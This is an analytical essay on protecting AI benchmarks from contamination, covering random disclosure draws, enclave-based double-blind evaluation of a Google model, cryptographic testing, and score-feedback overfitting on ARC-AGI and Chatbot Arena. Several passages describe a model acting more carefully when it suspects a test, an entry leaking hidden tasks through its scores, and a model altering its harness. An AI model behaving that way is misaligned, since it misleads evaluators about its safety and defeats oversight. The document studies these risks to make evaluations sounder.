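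The protocol doesn't show that anyone tested models on the registered items, either. An owner could register a well-made bank for the auditors and give the models a different one. The planned video benchmark reduces this risk by having institutions commit to the models' responses as well as the test cases, so the draw exposes both. An auditor who can run the models again could then check whether the responses are plausible.

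Once an item is revealed, it can no longer serve as a secret test item. If an owner independently draws 10 per cent of the same bank every month, about 41 per cent of the bank will be public after five months and 65 per cent after ten. The owner can slow this down by showing the drawn items only to a review panel that has promised confidentiality. NoCherry suggests such a panel for school and university entrance exams, where 5 per cent of a bank of 20,000 questions would give reviewers 1,000 to examine for bias. Readers then have to trust the panel's verdict, but they can still check that the owner didn't choose the items the panel saw.

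### Drawing the items for a test

NoCherry uses the draw to choose what outsiders may inspect. The method could be extended to choose the items for a test with the same steps, but NoCherry does not report this use.

The pharmacist would register all 100 questions, and the developer would freeze its model before the beacon value came out. The shuffle would then put the questions in a random order, with the first 50 forming the test and the next ten going to reviewers once the test was over. The pharmacist couldn't choose questions that suited a particular model, and the developer couldn't find out in advance which ones would come up. Everyone would know that question 37, for example, was on the test, but the salt would keep its contents hidden. Because the shuffle would pick both groups, the ten questions that reviewers saw would be a fair guide to the quality of the 50 that stayed secret.

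Somebody would still have to check that the harness used the right 50 questions. An auditor with access to the harness could check the hashes of the questions it sent against the registered list. If no auditor had access, the pharmacist would have to publish the questions and salts afterwards, and would lose half her bank. The one-name rule also stops an organiser from trying many draws and publishing only the best result.

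If a public program generates the test from a private seed, the beacon value can't be the seed on its own, because developers could generate the whole test as soon as the value appeared. NIST describes a refinement that fits this case. The organiser commits to a secret value beforehand, then derives the seed from the secret and the beacon value together. The organiser can't choose a convenient seed because the beacon value doesn't exist yet when they commit to the secret. Developers can't calculate the seed until the organiser reveals the secret, after which anyone can check the seed.

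### PeerBench's plan for proctored exams

NoCherry grew out of a larger proposal. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI models should sit supervised exams as people do, and outlines a platform called PeerBench. Two of NoCherry's three authors also worked on that paper, so NoCherry's adoption of the proposal is not an independent endorsement.

On PeerBench, contributors write private tests and commit to them before any registered model answers. Each test stays in a hidden pool until the platform retires it and publishes it with the answers and scores. At least three reviewers rate each test from −1 to 2. Contributors and reviewers put down a deposit, which they can lose for misconduct. The platform also uses public randomness to choose small parts of live tests to show reviewers, so a contributor can't prepare only those parts for inspection. It would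 show them as images to prevent copying, although a reviewer could photograph the screen or type out the text.

A model's score is an average of its test results, weighted by the quality of each test and the reputation of its contributor. If reviewers give a test an average rating q and its contributor has a reputation ρ, the proposed weight is

w = max{0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100)}.

A newcomer's test with a rating of 1 gets a weight of 0.7, while a test rated 0 from a contributor with a reputation of 200 gets 0.6. A well-known contributor's mediocre test would therefore count nearly as much as a newcomer's good one. Wohnig and colleagues describe the formula as open to change, and this part of it should be changed.

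The system for rating reviewers has a similar weakness. A reviewer's reputation depends on how closely their marks follow the consensus, and each reviewer can see the marks others have already given, so the easiest way to earn a good reputation is to copy them. A reviewer who is the only one to notice a wrong answer loses reputation, at least until the others look again. Hiding the marks until everyone has submitted would remove the temptation to copy.

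Wohnig and colleagues answer several objections to secret tests. Researchers learn a lot from studying the questions their models get wrong, so retired tests would remain available for practice. Readers may worry that the secret tests favour some approach, so the organisers would publish the spread of topics and difficulty with each release, and the questions later. Wohnig and colleagues suggest meeting the cost through submission fees, public money and an established host such as NIST. They accept that developers would get slower feedback, but think more reliable scores are worth the delay. I find their answer on cost the least convincing, because the plan needs a constant supply of good new tests and they don't estimate what those would cost.

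The hardest problem is when to test each model. Wohnig and colleagues state that scores are fairest when contributors write the test before the models are released, all models take it at the same time, and it is never used again. Otherwise a contributor can write questions to suit or trip up a known model, and testing a developer's first model can expose the questions before its second is tested. With single-use tests, however, developers would have to wait for the next test, contributors would have to write a whole new one each time, and scores from different tests would be hard to compare.

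The prototype instead mainly tests each new model on request, using whatever is in the pool. Wohnig and colleagues concede that a model's first score may be contaminated, but expect it to become fair as the platform retires the older tests. That works only if the new tests don't leak too. Under their principles, every model should run in a sealed environment, but in the prototype the models run on their developers' servers, which receive questions that are still in the pool for testing the next model.

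## The double-blind test of a Google model

PeerBench's prototype and Epoch AI's blind run of a Google system both sent the test questions to the developer of the model being tested. This happens in any test that uses a closed model's ordinary interface. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42 per cent of the papers reviewed may have leaked test data to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way.

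Newer private benchmarks still have the problem. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes a language test given to 53 models. A model must spot grammatical errors in 30 languages and translate English sentences into another language and back. When a company offers terms that rule out storing the questions or training on them, the team uses those terms. Other companies receive the questions under their standard terms. The team doesn't replace the questions, so the exposure grows with every model it tests.

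Burkert and colleagues argue that a leak would do limited harm because they never send the model the answers. A developer who found the sentences would still need linguists to say which ones contain an error. For now, no developer could get a reliable answer key from its own model, since even the best model scores only 0.36 on the grammar items, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The argument will weaken as models improve, and it is already weaker for the translations, which three language models from different companies grade using notes on what each sentence means. The model being tested never sees the notes, but the companies that run the grading models presumably receive them, and those companies also have models in the test.

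### Prompts that no model had processed

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way for outside evaluators to test a closed model without showing Google their questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the test double-blind because the evaluator can't see the model's weights (the numbers it consists of) and Google can't see the prompts. Until then, outside evaluators had relied on contracts and "zero-logging" arrangements, under which a company doesn't store the prompts it receives, to protect their questions.

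The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is small enough to run on a single processor. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates a preview of it to June 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* compares two later versions, 3.1 and 3.5. Google's description of the model as "frontier class" therefore overstates how advanced it is.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model first, using prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. AILuminate checks whether a model responds harmfully to requests in twelve categories, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

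AILuminate has over 24,000 prompts per language, according to MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*. Developers can use a practice set, while MLCommons keeps other prompts hidden for official tests. According to the technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the pilot drew on a reserve that no model had ever processed. Outside suppliers wrote the prompts under non-disclosure agreements and rules about where the text could come from. MLCommons did not share them widely even with the working groups that define the hazards and decide what counts as a violation. Those groups include AVERI representatives.

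Keeping test prompts in reserve can't stop a developer from practising on prompts of the same style, because MLCommons publishes the categories and gives out practice material.

### Running a model inside a locked machine

The test ran in a *secure enclave*, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinates the two parties. The design has seven steps:

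1. Google provides a mock interface, a stand-in that accepts prompts and returns answers in the right format but contains no real model. The evaluator writes its test code against this.
2. One party starts the enclave on a cloud service and pays for it. Its only special power is that it can switch the enclave off.
3. Each party asks the enclave for an *attestation*, which is signed proof of the software it is running.
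4. Google uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the prompts, through encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
5. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it. Nothing runs until both have done so.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever party, or parties, they agreed on.
7. The enclave shuts down and destroys the key to its memory.

Attestation starts in the factory, where the chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate that anyone can use to check the chip's signature. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, and the chip signs the hashes. The evaluator sends a fresh random number with its request and checks that the reply contains it, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.

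A hash means little to an evaluator who doesn't know which program it belongs to. The design therefore calls for software with public source code that always compiles to the same file. Anyone can then build the file, hash it and compare the result with the attestation.

A match shows which program is running, but the program could still be unsafe. If it allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in after the attestation and change it. The enclave's operating system therefore has to block remote logins, and its programs must have no way to send out private data.

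### Code with parts blacked out

When the code contains no secrets, both parties can read it. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short public program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes everything. A commercial model needs a different arrangement, because the program that runs it contains trade secrets, and an evaluator may also want to hide how it marks the answers.

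PySyft lets each party black out parts of its code, provided that those parts use only operations from an agreed list. A language model's program is largely a long series of simple, well-known operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Google's secret is which ones it uses and in what order. No operation on the list can send data out of the enclave, and a checking program confirms that the blacked-out lines call nothing else. The evaluator therefore knows that those lines can't pass on its prompts, even though it can't tell what they calculate.

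Hidden code could also smuggle information out in the results, and the amount would be limited by how much the results contain. If Google learned only how many of 1,000 prompts had produced a harmful response, there would be 1,001 possible results, which could carry about 10 bits of information, or roughly two letters of text. Full responses could carry much more.

A diagram in the technical report shows only aggregate figures leaving the enclave. In the account of the AILuminate run, however, AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and its staff evaluated them. This didn't expose the prompts to Google, which could see neither them nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. But it gave Google a reason to check AVERI's code carefully, because a program that could read the weights might have copied them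 into the output.

The pilot did not fully follow the plan. Gemini's software uses both public operations and some of Google's own, and the team decided that replacing Google's would take too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or check all of it against a list. Trask and colleagues write that AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. For the unchecked code, it had to rely on Google's good faith and on whatever limits the rest of the enclave placed on outgoing data.

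### What the pilot measured

Trask and colleagues report that the system worked, but they give no scores, number of prompts or running times for either evaluation. Their figure for the extra computing, less than 5 per cent, comes from a 2023 article by the chip maker NVIDIA, not from the pilot. MLCommons allows only its own official AILuminate results to be published, which may explain why there is no score for AVERI's run, but not why the number of prompts is missing or why there are no results from Singapore.

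They also describe no check that the model in the enclave was the one Google's customers use. The attestation identifies the software, but Google supplied the weights and AVERI couldn't look at them. AVERI could have checked by sending the same practice prompts to the enclave and to the public service, which would reveal nothing secret because developers already have those prompts. If each gave harmful responses to about 5 per cent of 500 prompts, the difference between the two rates would have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so the check would reliably detect a gap of about 4 points. AVERI could use the gap to judge how far its result applied to the product, although a gap wouldn't prove that Google had swapped the model, since the public service may have extra filters.

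The pilot did establish that two organisations were willing to put real secrets into the same enclave. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used PySyft to run GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. The model and the dataset were both public, so neither side risked exposing a secret.

Citing that trial, Trask and colleagues see legal agreements and code review, rather than computing costs, as the main obstacle to wider use. Larger models will also need more hardware. The pilot ran on one NVIDIA H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 13 of them just to hold its parameters. The protected system would then have to include every processor and every connection between them, which the team plans to work on next.

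### Google on both sides

Enclaves protect a customer from a dishonest cloud provider. Trask and colleagues argue that the provider could cheat only by colluding with the chip maker, so a customer who thinks this unlikely can trust the enclave. The customer also has to trust the chip maker to keep its keys safe and to write sound firmware, the built-in software that nobody outside the company can inspect. Trask and colleagues point out that this firmware is the same for every customer, so a cloud operator can't use it to target one of them.

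The argument works best when the cloud provider has no interest in the test. Here the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model and stood to gain the most from seeing the prompts. A Google service also signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders could not exactly rebuild the operating system from its source code, because the build process uses private signing keys. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Google's service requires more trust in Google, and they leave fixing both problems to future work.

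This concession matters because if Google vouches for the software, a dishonest Google might be able to approve an altered version without the chip maker's help, and the collusion argument no longer applies. There is no sign that Google did this. An evaluator could avoid most of the problem by renting the enclave from one of Google's competitors and checking the chip makers' signatures itself.

The people involved were not fully separate either. Andrew Trask, the first author, lists both Google and OpenMined as affiliations, and Google was among the early funders of PySyft. Half of the report's 30 authors list Google, and the rest belong to other organisations that took part. An attempt by an outside security team to extract the prompts from a similar enclave would provide better evidence.

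The arrangement protects better against accidents than against fraud. Prompts sent through an ordinary interface may be logged, and a team that collects training data from the logs may never notice that some of the prompts came from a test. The enclave shouldn't keep such a log, but the unchecked code is the weak point here too, because model-serving software often records requests by default.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help contain very capable models. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its harness, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop. But the attestation they describe measures each layer of software as it loads, and they assume in their warning about remote logins that someone could change the code afterwards without being noticed. To stop a model mid-test, the enclave would have to keep checking itself while it ran.

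### TRUCE and the cost of trusting nobody

Rajore and colleagues, at Microsoft Research India, had proposed testing models in enclaves two years before the pilot. Their platform, TRUCE, offers five ways to run a private benchmark, which differ in whom the parties have to trust:

- the model's owner, who receives the questions through the usual interface;
- the benchmark's owner, who downloads an open model and runs the test alone;
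- a third party that receives both the model and the questions;
- the makers and operators of an enclave;
- nobody, because cryptography protects both sides.

NIST's new programme is an example of the third-party arrangement. Its first tests are for models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*.

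The cryptographic version uses *secure multi-party computation*, in which two computers work on data that neither can read. A simple form splits each secret number into two random-looking parts, one for each computer, and neither part reveals anything by itself. For example, if counting starts again from 0 after 99, the number 7 could be split into 52 and 55, because their sum, 107, wraps around to 7. To add two secret numbers, each computer adds the parts it holds. To multiply them, the computers have to exchange further disguised numbers, and a language model does billions of multiplications for each word.

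Rajore and colleagues measured running time and data exchange on four public models. The table gives the time per test item in seconds and, for the cryptographic version, the data that the two computers exchanged over the whole test set.

| Model | Third party | Enclave | Cryptography | Data exchanged (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (images) | 0.00055 | 0.00058 | 0.329 | 3,167 |
| BERT-Base | 0.00137 | 0.00161 | 1.322 | 1,442 |
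| Airavata | 0.00832 | 0.00845 | 12.157 | 75,711 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.05298 | 0.05354 | 12.269 | 198,997 |

The enclave added 1 per cent to the running time of Llama2-7B, the slowest of the four, and 18 per cent to that of BERT-Base, a much smaller model. The difference is probably because fixed overhead makes up a larger share of the running time when each item takes about a millisecond. These figures measure enclave overhead, which the Google pilot did not, though they come from other models on another company's cloud.

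Evaluating Llama2-7B with cryptography took 232 times as long as with the third-party arrangement. At that rate, the test set of 5,153 items would take about 17.5 hours instead of four and a half minutes, and the computers would have to exchange 39 gigabytes for each item. Rajore and colleagues call this tractable, which is fair for a small model and short texts. But they timed samples of 100 tokens, and a model that writes a long answer has to repeat the calculation for each new token.

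The cryptographic method requires both parties to know the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), though not its weights. The fastest versions also assume that both parties run the agreed program faithfully. Developers who treat their architecture as a trade secret are unlikely to reveal it, so an enclave is currently the more realistic choice for commercial models.

An enclave can also stop the owner from showing auditors a good question bank and then testing models on a worse one, which NoCherry's draw doesn't prevent. Rajore and colleagues propose that the owner publish a commitment to the bank, and that the enclave check the questions against that commitment before the test starts.

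### Secret prompts can still be the wrong prompts

Running a test in an enclave doesn't show whether the prompts resemble what people actually ask. MLCommons warns that experts wrote its prompts to be clear-cut and easy to assess, and that a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness. Someone who wants dangerous help may disguise the request or spread it over several messages, so a model could refuse every AILuminate prompt and still help that person. The Singapore prompts address one gap, since a general set may miss content that is harmful mainly in one country.

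The marking can also be wrong, and small error rates distort the results when harmful responses are rare. If a model responds harmfully to 5 per cent of prompts, and the marker catches 90 per cent of those responses but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones, the reported rate is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.25 per cent, nearly double the true rate. MLCommons says that its automatic marking adds noise to the results. AVERI's staff may well have done better, but Trask and colleagues don't describe how the staff marked the responses or how often they agreed with each other.

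As with FrontierMath, secrecy makes such mistakes harder to find. A developer also can't fix a weakness if it learns only that 9 per cent of its model's responses were harmful. The evaluator could release a small random sample of prompts and responses after each test and replace those prompts with others from the reserve.

The enclave hides the prompts from the company, but the model still has to read them. A blunt request for instructions to make a weapon may look like a test even to a model that has never seen it before. If the model is more careful when it suspects a test, its score will make it look safer than it is. Keeping the wording secret won't prevent this, because the model can recognize the test by its style. More broadly, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model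 is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings in which evaluators tested the model.

An evaluator could look for this effect by rewriting the same requests as ordinary conversations and running both versions in the enclave. If harmful responses rose from 2 to 8 per cent, the original prompts would have understated the risk. The evaluator could not tell from the two rates alone whether the model had identified the blunt prompts as a test or the indirect wording had bypassed its safeguards.

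## ARC-AGI, a hidden test scored many times

An enclave can hide test prompts from a developer, but the evaluator usually still reports a score. A developer can learn very little about the test items from one score, but with thousands of scores on the same hidden test, they can adjust a system to suit those items without seeing any of them. The makers of ARC-AGI came to see this *score feedback* as a serious weakness in the first version of their test.

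### Coloured grids and who sees them

François Chollet, an AI researcher, started the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests in 2019. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be that loose objects fall to the bottom. The system then gets a new grid and has two attempts to produce the matching output. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns in ten colours. Every task has its own rule, and people can solve the tasks without special knowledge.

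The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded in 2024, divides the tasks into sets by who may see them.

| Version | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 400 for training, 400 for evaluation | 100, added in 2024 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 120 for evaluation, plus training tasks | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 25 | 55 | 55 |

Anyone can download the public tasks. The Foundation runs commercial models on the semi-private set, which sends those tasks to the developers' servers. It requires developers to agree not to retain the tasks, and accepts that some may leak over time. The private set is for contest entries. In 2024 these ran on a Kaggle machine with one graphics processor, a 12-hour limit and no internet connection, so information about the tasks could get out mainly through the score. AI companies are among the Foundation's donors,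 but under ARC Prize's testing policy sponsors have no access to the hidden sets and no control over publication.

### One hundred tasks and some ten thousand scores

The first version's private set stayed the same from 2019 onwards. Contests in 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024 all used its 100 tasks, and contestants saw their scores while still working on their entries. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) estimate that "on the order of 10,000" scores had been returned by then. That may be too low, since they also count 17,789 entries in the 2024 contest alone, though some of those may have crashed without getting a score.

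The sets also differed in difficulty. Seven systems on the 2024 leaderboard for commercial models had scores on both the public evaluation set and the semi-private set, and six did better on the public one. The largest gap was 15 points, for a system that scored 62.8 per cent on the public tasks and 47.5 on the semi-private ones. At the time, the organisers treated any gap above 10 points as overfitting. But they also suspected the sets were unequally hard, and they now describe the public tasks as easier in their policy. We therefore can't tell from the gap alone how much of it came from overfitting.

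### Balancing the sets with human results

Before dividing the ARC-AGI-2 tasks into sets, the Foundation tested them on people. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 407 people made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids and solved 62 per cent of them. The team kept only tasks that at least two people had solved, then divided them so that the average human success rate differed by no more than 1 percentage point between the public, semi-private and private sets.

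The human results are too noisy to establish that the sets match within 1 point. Between two and ten people attempted each task. If the average was seven people per task and 75% of attempts succeeded, the success rate for a set of 120 tasks has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two sets has a standard error of about 2 points. The true difficulties could easily differ by 4 points. The team also preferred newly written tasks for the hidden sets and left previously published ones in the public set. Matching two different pools on noisy human results can introduce the bias that Engstrom and colleagues found in ImageNet V2. Tasks that are equally hard for people also may not be equally hard for an AI system, particularly if it has trained on the older ones.

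ARC Prize's policy nevertheless accepts an outside team's ARC-AGI-2 result only if the public and semi-private scores agree within 3 points. An uncontaminated system that can solve half of all such tasks would pass this check only about 36 per cent of the time, because with 120 independent tasks in each set, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of 6.5 points. The policy allows a more realistic 10-point difference for ARC-AGI-1.

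### What a score gives away

Suppose 27 entries can each solve half of all tasks of a certain kind. On 100 independent tasks, each score has a standard error of 5 points. If the entries' errors are independent, the highest of the 27 scores is on average two standard errors, or 10 points, too high, so the best entry will seem to solve 60 per cent. With k entries and n tasks, this excess grows roughly in proportion to √((ln k)/n), so it rises slowly as entries are added. With a thousand entries, it would be only about 16 points.

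Contestants can do much better than this if they build on earlier scores. Take a test of 100 yes-or-no questions and a contestant who knows none of the answers. The contestant submits a list of random answers, keeps the list if it scores above 50, and reverses every answer if it scores below 50. Either way, the resulting list has about 54 correct answers on average. After k lists, the contestant answers each question by majority vote among them. The expected score is about

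Φ(√(2k/(πn))),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. While k is much smaller than n, the error grows in proportion to √(k/n), so a hundred times as many scores produce ten times the error.

| Scores received | Best of that many random lists | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 60% | 66% |
| 100 | 63% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 99% |

On new questions, the contestant would still get 50 per cent in every case.

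The same trick fails on ARC-AGI because a random grid is almost never right. A contestant learns from a score only when their program already solves some of the 100 hidden tasks, so honest adaptation mostly means keeping techniques that happen to help on those 100.

A dishonest contestant could learn much more, because the entry is a program that reads the hidden tasks as it runs. If the program can solve 20 of them, it can leak a number from 0 to 20 through its score by choosing how many to answer correctly. A ten-by-ten grid in ten colours contains about 332 bits of information and each score carries 4.4, so 76 entries would be enough to copy one grid. ARC Prize requires winners to publish their code, which should expose any answers written into it.

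### Limiting the feedback

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard that reveals less. It changes a contestant's displayed score only when a new entry beats the previous best by a set step, and it rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of that step. With a step of 5 points and a displayed score of 50, an entry scoring 53 leaves the display at 50, while one scoring 57 raises it to 55. The contestant would therefore learn nothing from most of the random lists in the example above.

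The guarantee covers only the best score so far, which lets Blum and Hardt avoid a known mathematical limit on answering long series of adaptive questions accurately. They assume that the items are drawn independently from the population the contest is about, and that contestants learn about them only through the leaderboard. The error is then at most of the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3).

This guarantee is weak with 100 tasks. Even ignoring the logarithm and the constants, the error could be 22 points, and reducing it to 5 would take about 8,000 tasks. Contestants can also weaken the protection by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts would require about 80,000 tasks. These are worst-case limits, but the Ladder worked well when Blum and Hardt tested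 it on real entries from a Kaggle contest.

In the *reusable holdout*, which Dwork and colleagues also published in 2015, the custodian compares each result on the hidden items with the corresponding result on a set the analyst can see. If the two roughly agree, the custodian returns the visible result, and the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, the custodian returns the hidden result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the custodian retires the hidden set. Adding noise to k adaptive answers on n hidden items can reduce the order of the error from √(k/n) to k^(1/4)/√n. With 10,000 answers on 10,000 items, the error falls from 1, which is useless, to 0.1. With the same number of answers on 100 items, the error is too large to be useful either way.

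This method assumes that the visible and hidden items come from the same population. In ARC-AGI-1, the public tasks were easier than the hidden ones, so a system could have used up the budget without overfitting.

ARC Prize chose a simpler remedy for its 2025 contest, using the semi-private set for the leaderboard shown during the competition and the private set for the final ranking. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries and that the winner solved 24 per cent of the private tasks. The split stops contestants from tuning entries on private scores during the contest, but it does not remove all risk of overfitting to the private set, although Chollet and colleagues had predicted in 2024 that it would. The winner's score is still the highest of many, and the Foundation is running ARC-AGI-2 for a second year, so contestants begin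 that year knowing which methods did well on the private set.

### How much contestants overfit in practice

Kaggle contests are a good test of the theory because many of them use one hidden set for the running leaderboard and another for the final result. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on the two sets in more than 100 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This fits with the stable rankings on ImageNet V2, which Roelofs also worked on. A contestant could use the leaderboard to extract answers, as in the majority-vote attack, but most use it to choose between sensible methods. Similar methods make similar mistakes, so their scores involve fewer independent chances to get lucky.

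The finding may not carry over to ARC-AGI-1, whose private set had only 100 tasks and was used in four contests. But the semi-private set allows a rough check, because entrants in the 2020 and 2024 contests received no scores on it. The ARChitects, who won in 2024, scored 53.5 per cent on the private tasks and 56.0 per cent on the semi-private ones. The 2020 winner scored 20 and 17 per cent. If years of feedback had inflated the private scores by 20 points, the ARChitects should have scored much lower on the semi-private set. However, with 100 tasks in each set, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points for the ARChitects, and the sets may not be equally hard. Moderate overfitting could therefore have gone unnoticed.

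### Chatbot Arena and its 27 private models

Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of questions to overfit. Visitors type a question, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. Developers can still use the votes as feedback. The figure of 27 private versions that Cruz and Aji mention comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Meta tested these versions before it released Llama 4, and was one of a few companies that could withdraw results they didn't like.

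Access to the data was also unequal. Google and OpenAI had received an estimated 19.2 and 20.4 per cent of all Arena data, respectively. In an experiment, training on Arena data raised performance on ArenaHard, a test with the same kind of questions, by up to 112 per cent in relative terms. This demonstrates distributional contamination, but it does not show how much anyone's Arena ranking rose because of it.

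The Arena's operators disputed the study's conclusions. They replied that the test isn't unfair just because one developer submits more models than another. They also said that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, which prevents the company from reporting its best private result.

As with a sealed test, the published score includes the winner's luck unless it comes only from votes cast after the company chose that version. Even then, the company has picked the version whose style Arena voters liked best, and that style may not make the answers any more accurate.

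### Games without instructions

By 2026, ARC Prize was more worried about models practicing on similar puzzles than about score feedback. A developer can repeatedly have a model invent and solve puzzles in the ARC format, check the answers with a program, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the third version of the test, this can produce millions of tasks and cover the format so densely that little in the hidden tasks is new to the model.

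The paper's evidence that models have trained on ARC material comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The model could have learned these colours from the public tasks, so this doesn't show that hidden tasks leaked. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of what models learn from such puzzles, cites reports that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, which are meant for that use.

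ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the moves do and how to win. The system's score for each level is (h/a)², up to a cap, where h is the number of moves a strong human tester needed the first time they saw the level and a is the number the system needs. A system that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 therefore gets 1 per cent.

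The Foundation withheld 110 of the 135 games. It deliberately made the hidden games work differently from the public ones, with little overlap, and it doesn't publish their informal names, which might hint at the goal. This protects better against practice on the public games, but it rules out the comparison that the human calibration of ARC-AGI-2 was meant to allow. A reusable holdout couldn't work either, since the public and hidden games come from different populations.

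It is unclear even whether the public games are easier or harder than the hidden ones. The paper describes them as materially easier than the hidden games, while ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. This matters because the Foundation's policy treats a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores as a warning sign of a leak. That makes sense if systems normally do better on the public games, but if they normally do better on the semi-private ones, a leak would widen the gap.

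Before the launch, the Foundation had researchers build harnesses around a model using three public games, then tested the harnesses on public games the researchers hadn't seen. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0 per cent both with and without the harness. The paper concludes that gains from such harnesses don't transfer to unseen games. But the game with the 97.1 per cent score isn't one of the three it lists as the researchers' targets, which suggests that the gains transferred to some new games and not to others.

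Contestants in 2026 have had similar trouble. One prizewinner told ARC Prize that checks on the public games did not reliably predict scores on the hidden leaderboard.

### One model, two harnesses

In March 2026, the best official score on the semi-private games was 0.5 per cent. By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes Sol's low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move. With OpenAI's own harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised older parts of the conversation, Sol scored 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

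When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the Foundation tested it with two setups. The *Standard* harness is the same for every company, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter* uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and condensing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games.

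| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model has to reconstruct its understanding of a game from its notes before every move. The adapter saves it that work, which probably explains why the 99.9 per cent run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7 per cent run. Every run in the table exceeded the testing policy's cap of $10,000 per run. The adapter score was still 96.7 per cent with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. The retained and condensed conversation may therefore account for most of the improvement, but the Foundation didn't test it separately from the preserved reasoning.

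Small differences in the table aren't very reliable, because ARC Prize reports single runs rather than averages. *PotARCin* shows that a model can solve different tasks in two runs with nearly the same total. GPT-5.4 solved 185 of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

The two headline scores measure different systems. The 62.7 is for comparing models under equal conditions, while the 99.9 shows what Astra can do with its maker's own software. Many reports compared the 99.9 with Sol's 7.8, which came from the Standard harness, and TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did so. They should have compared 62.7 with 7.8 or, as a rougher comparison, 99.9 with 38.3, although OpenAI measured the 38.3 itself.

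Chollet's rule lets developers use general settings available to all their customers, but nothing made for the benchmark. The rule is sensible, but it still allows some score feedback, since OpenAI looked for better settings after seeing a low score. Two general-purpose settings leave little room for overfitting, though a developer that tried fifty combinations and published the best result would have more. ARC Prize now plans to report both conditions, clearly labelled, which leaves developers less freedom to choose.

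### Why hidden tests fill up as fast as public ones

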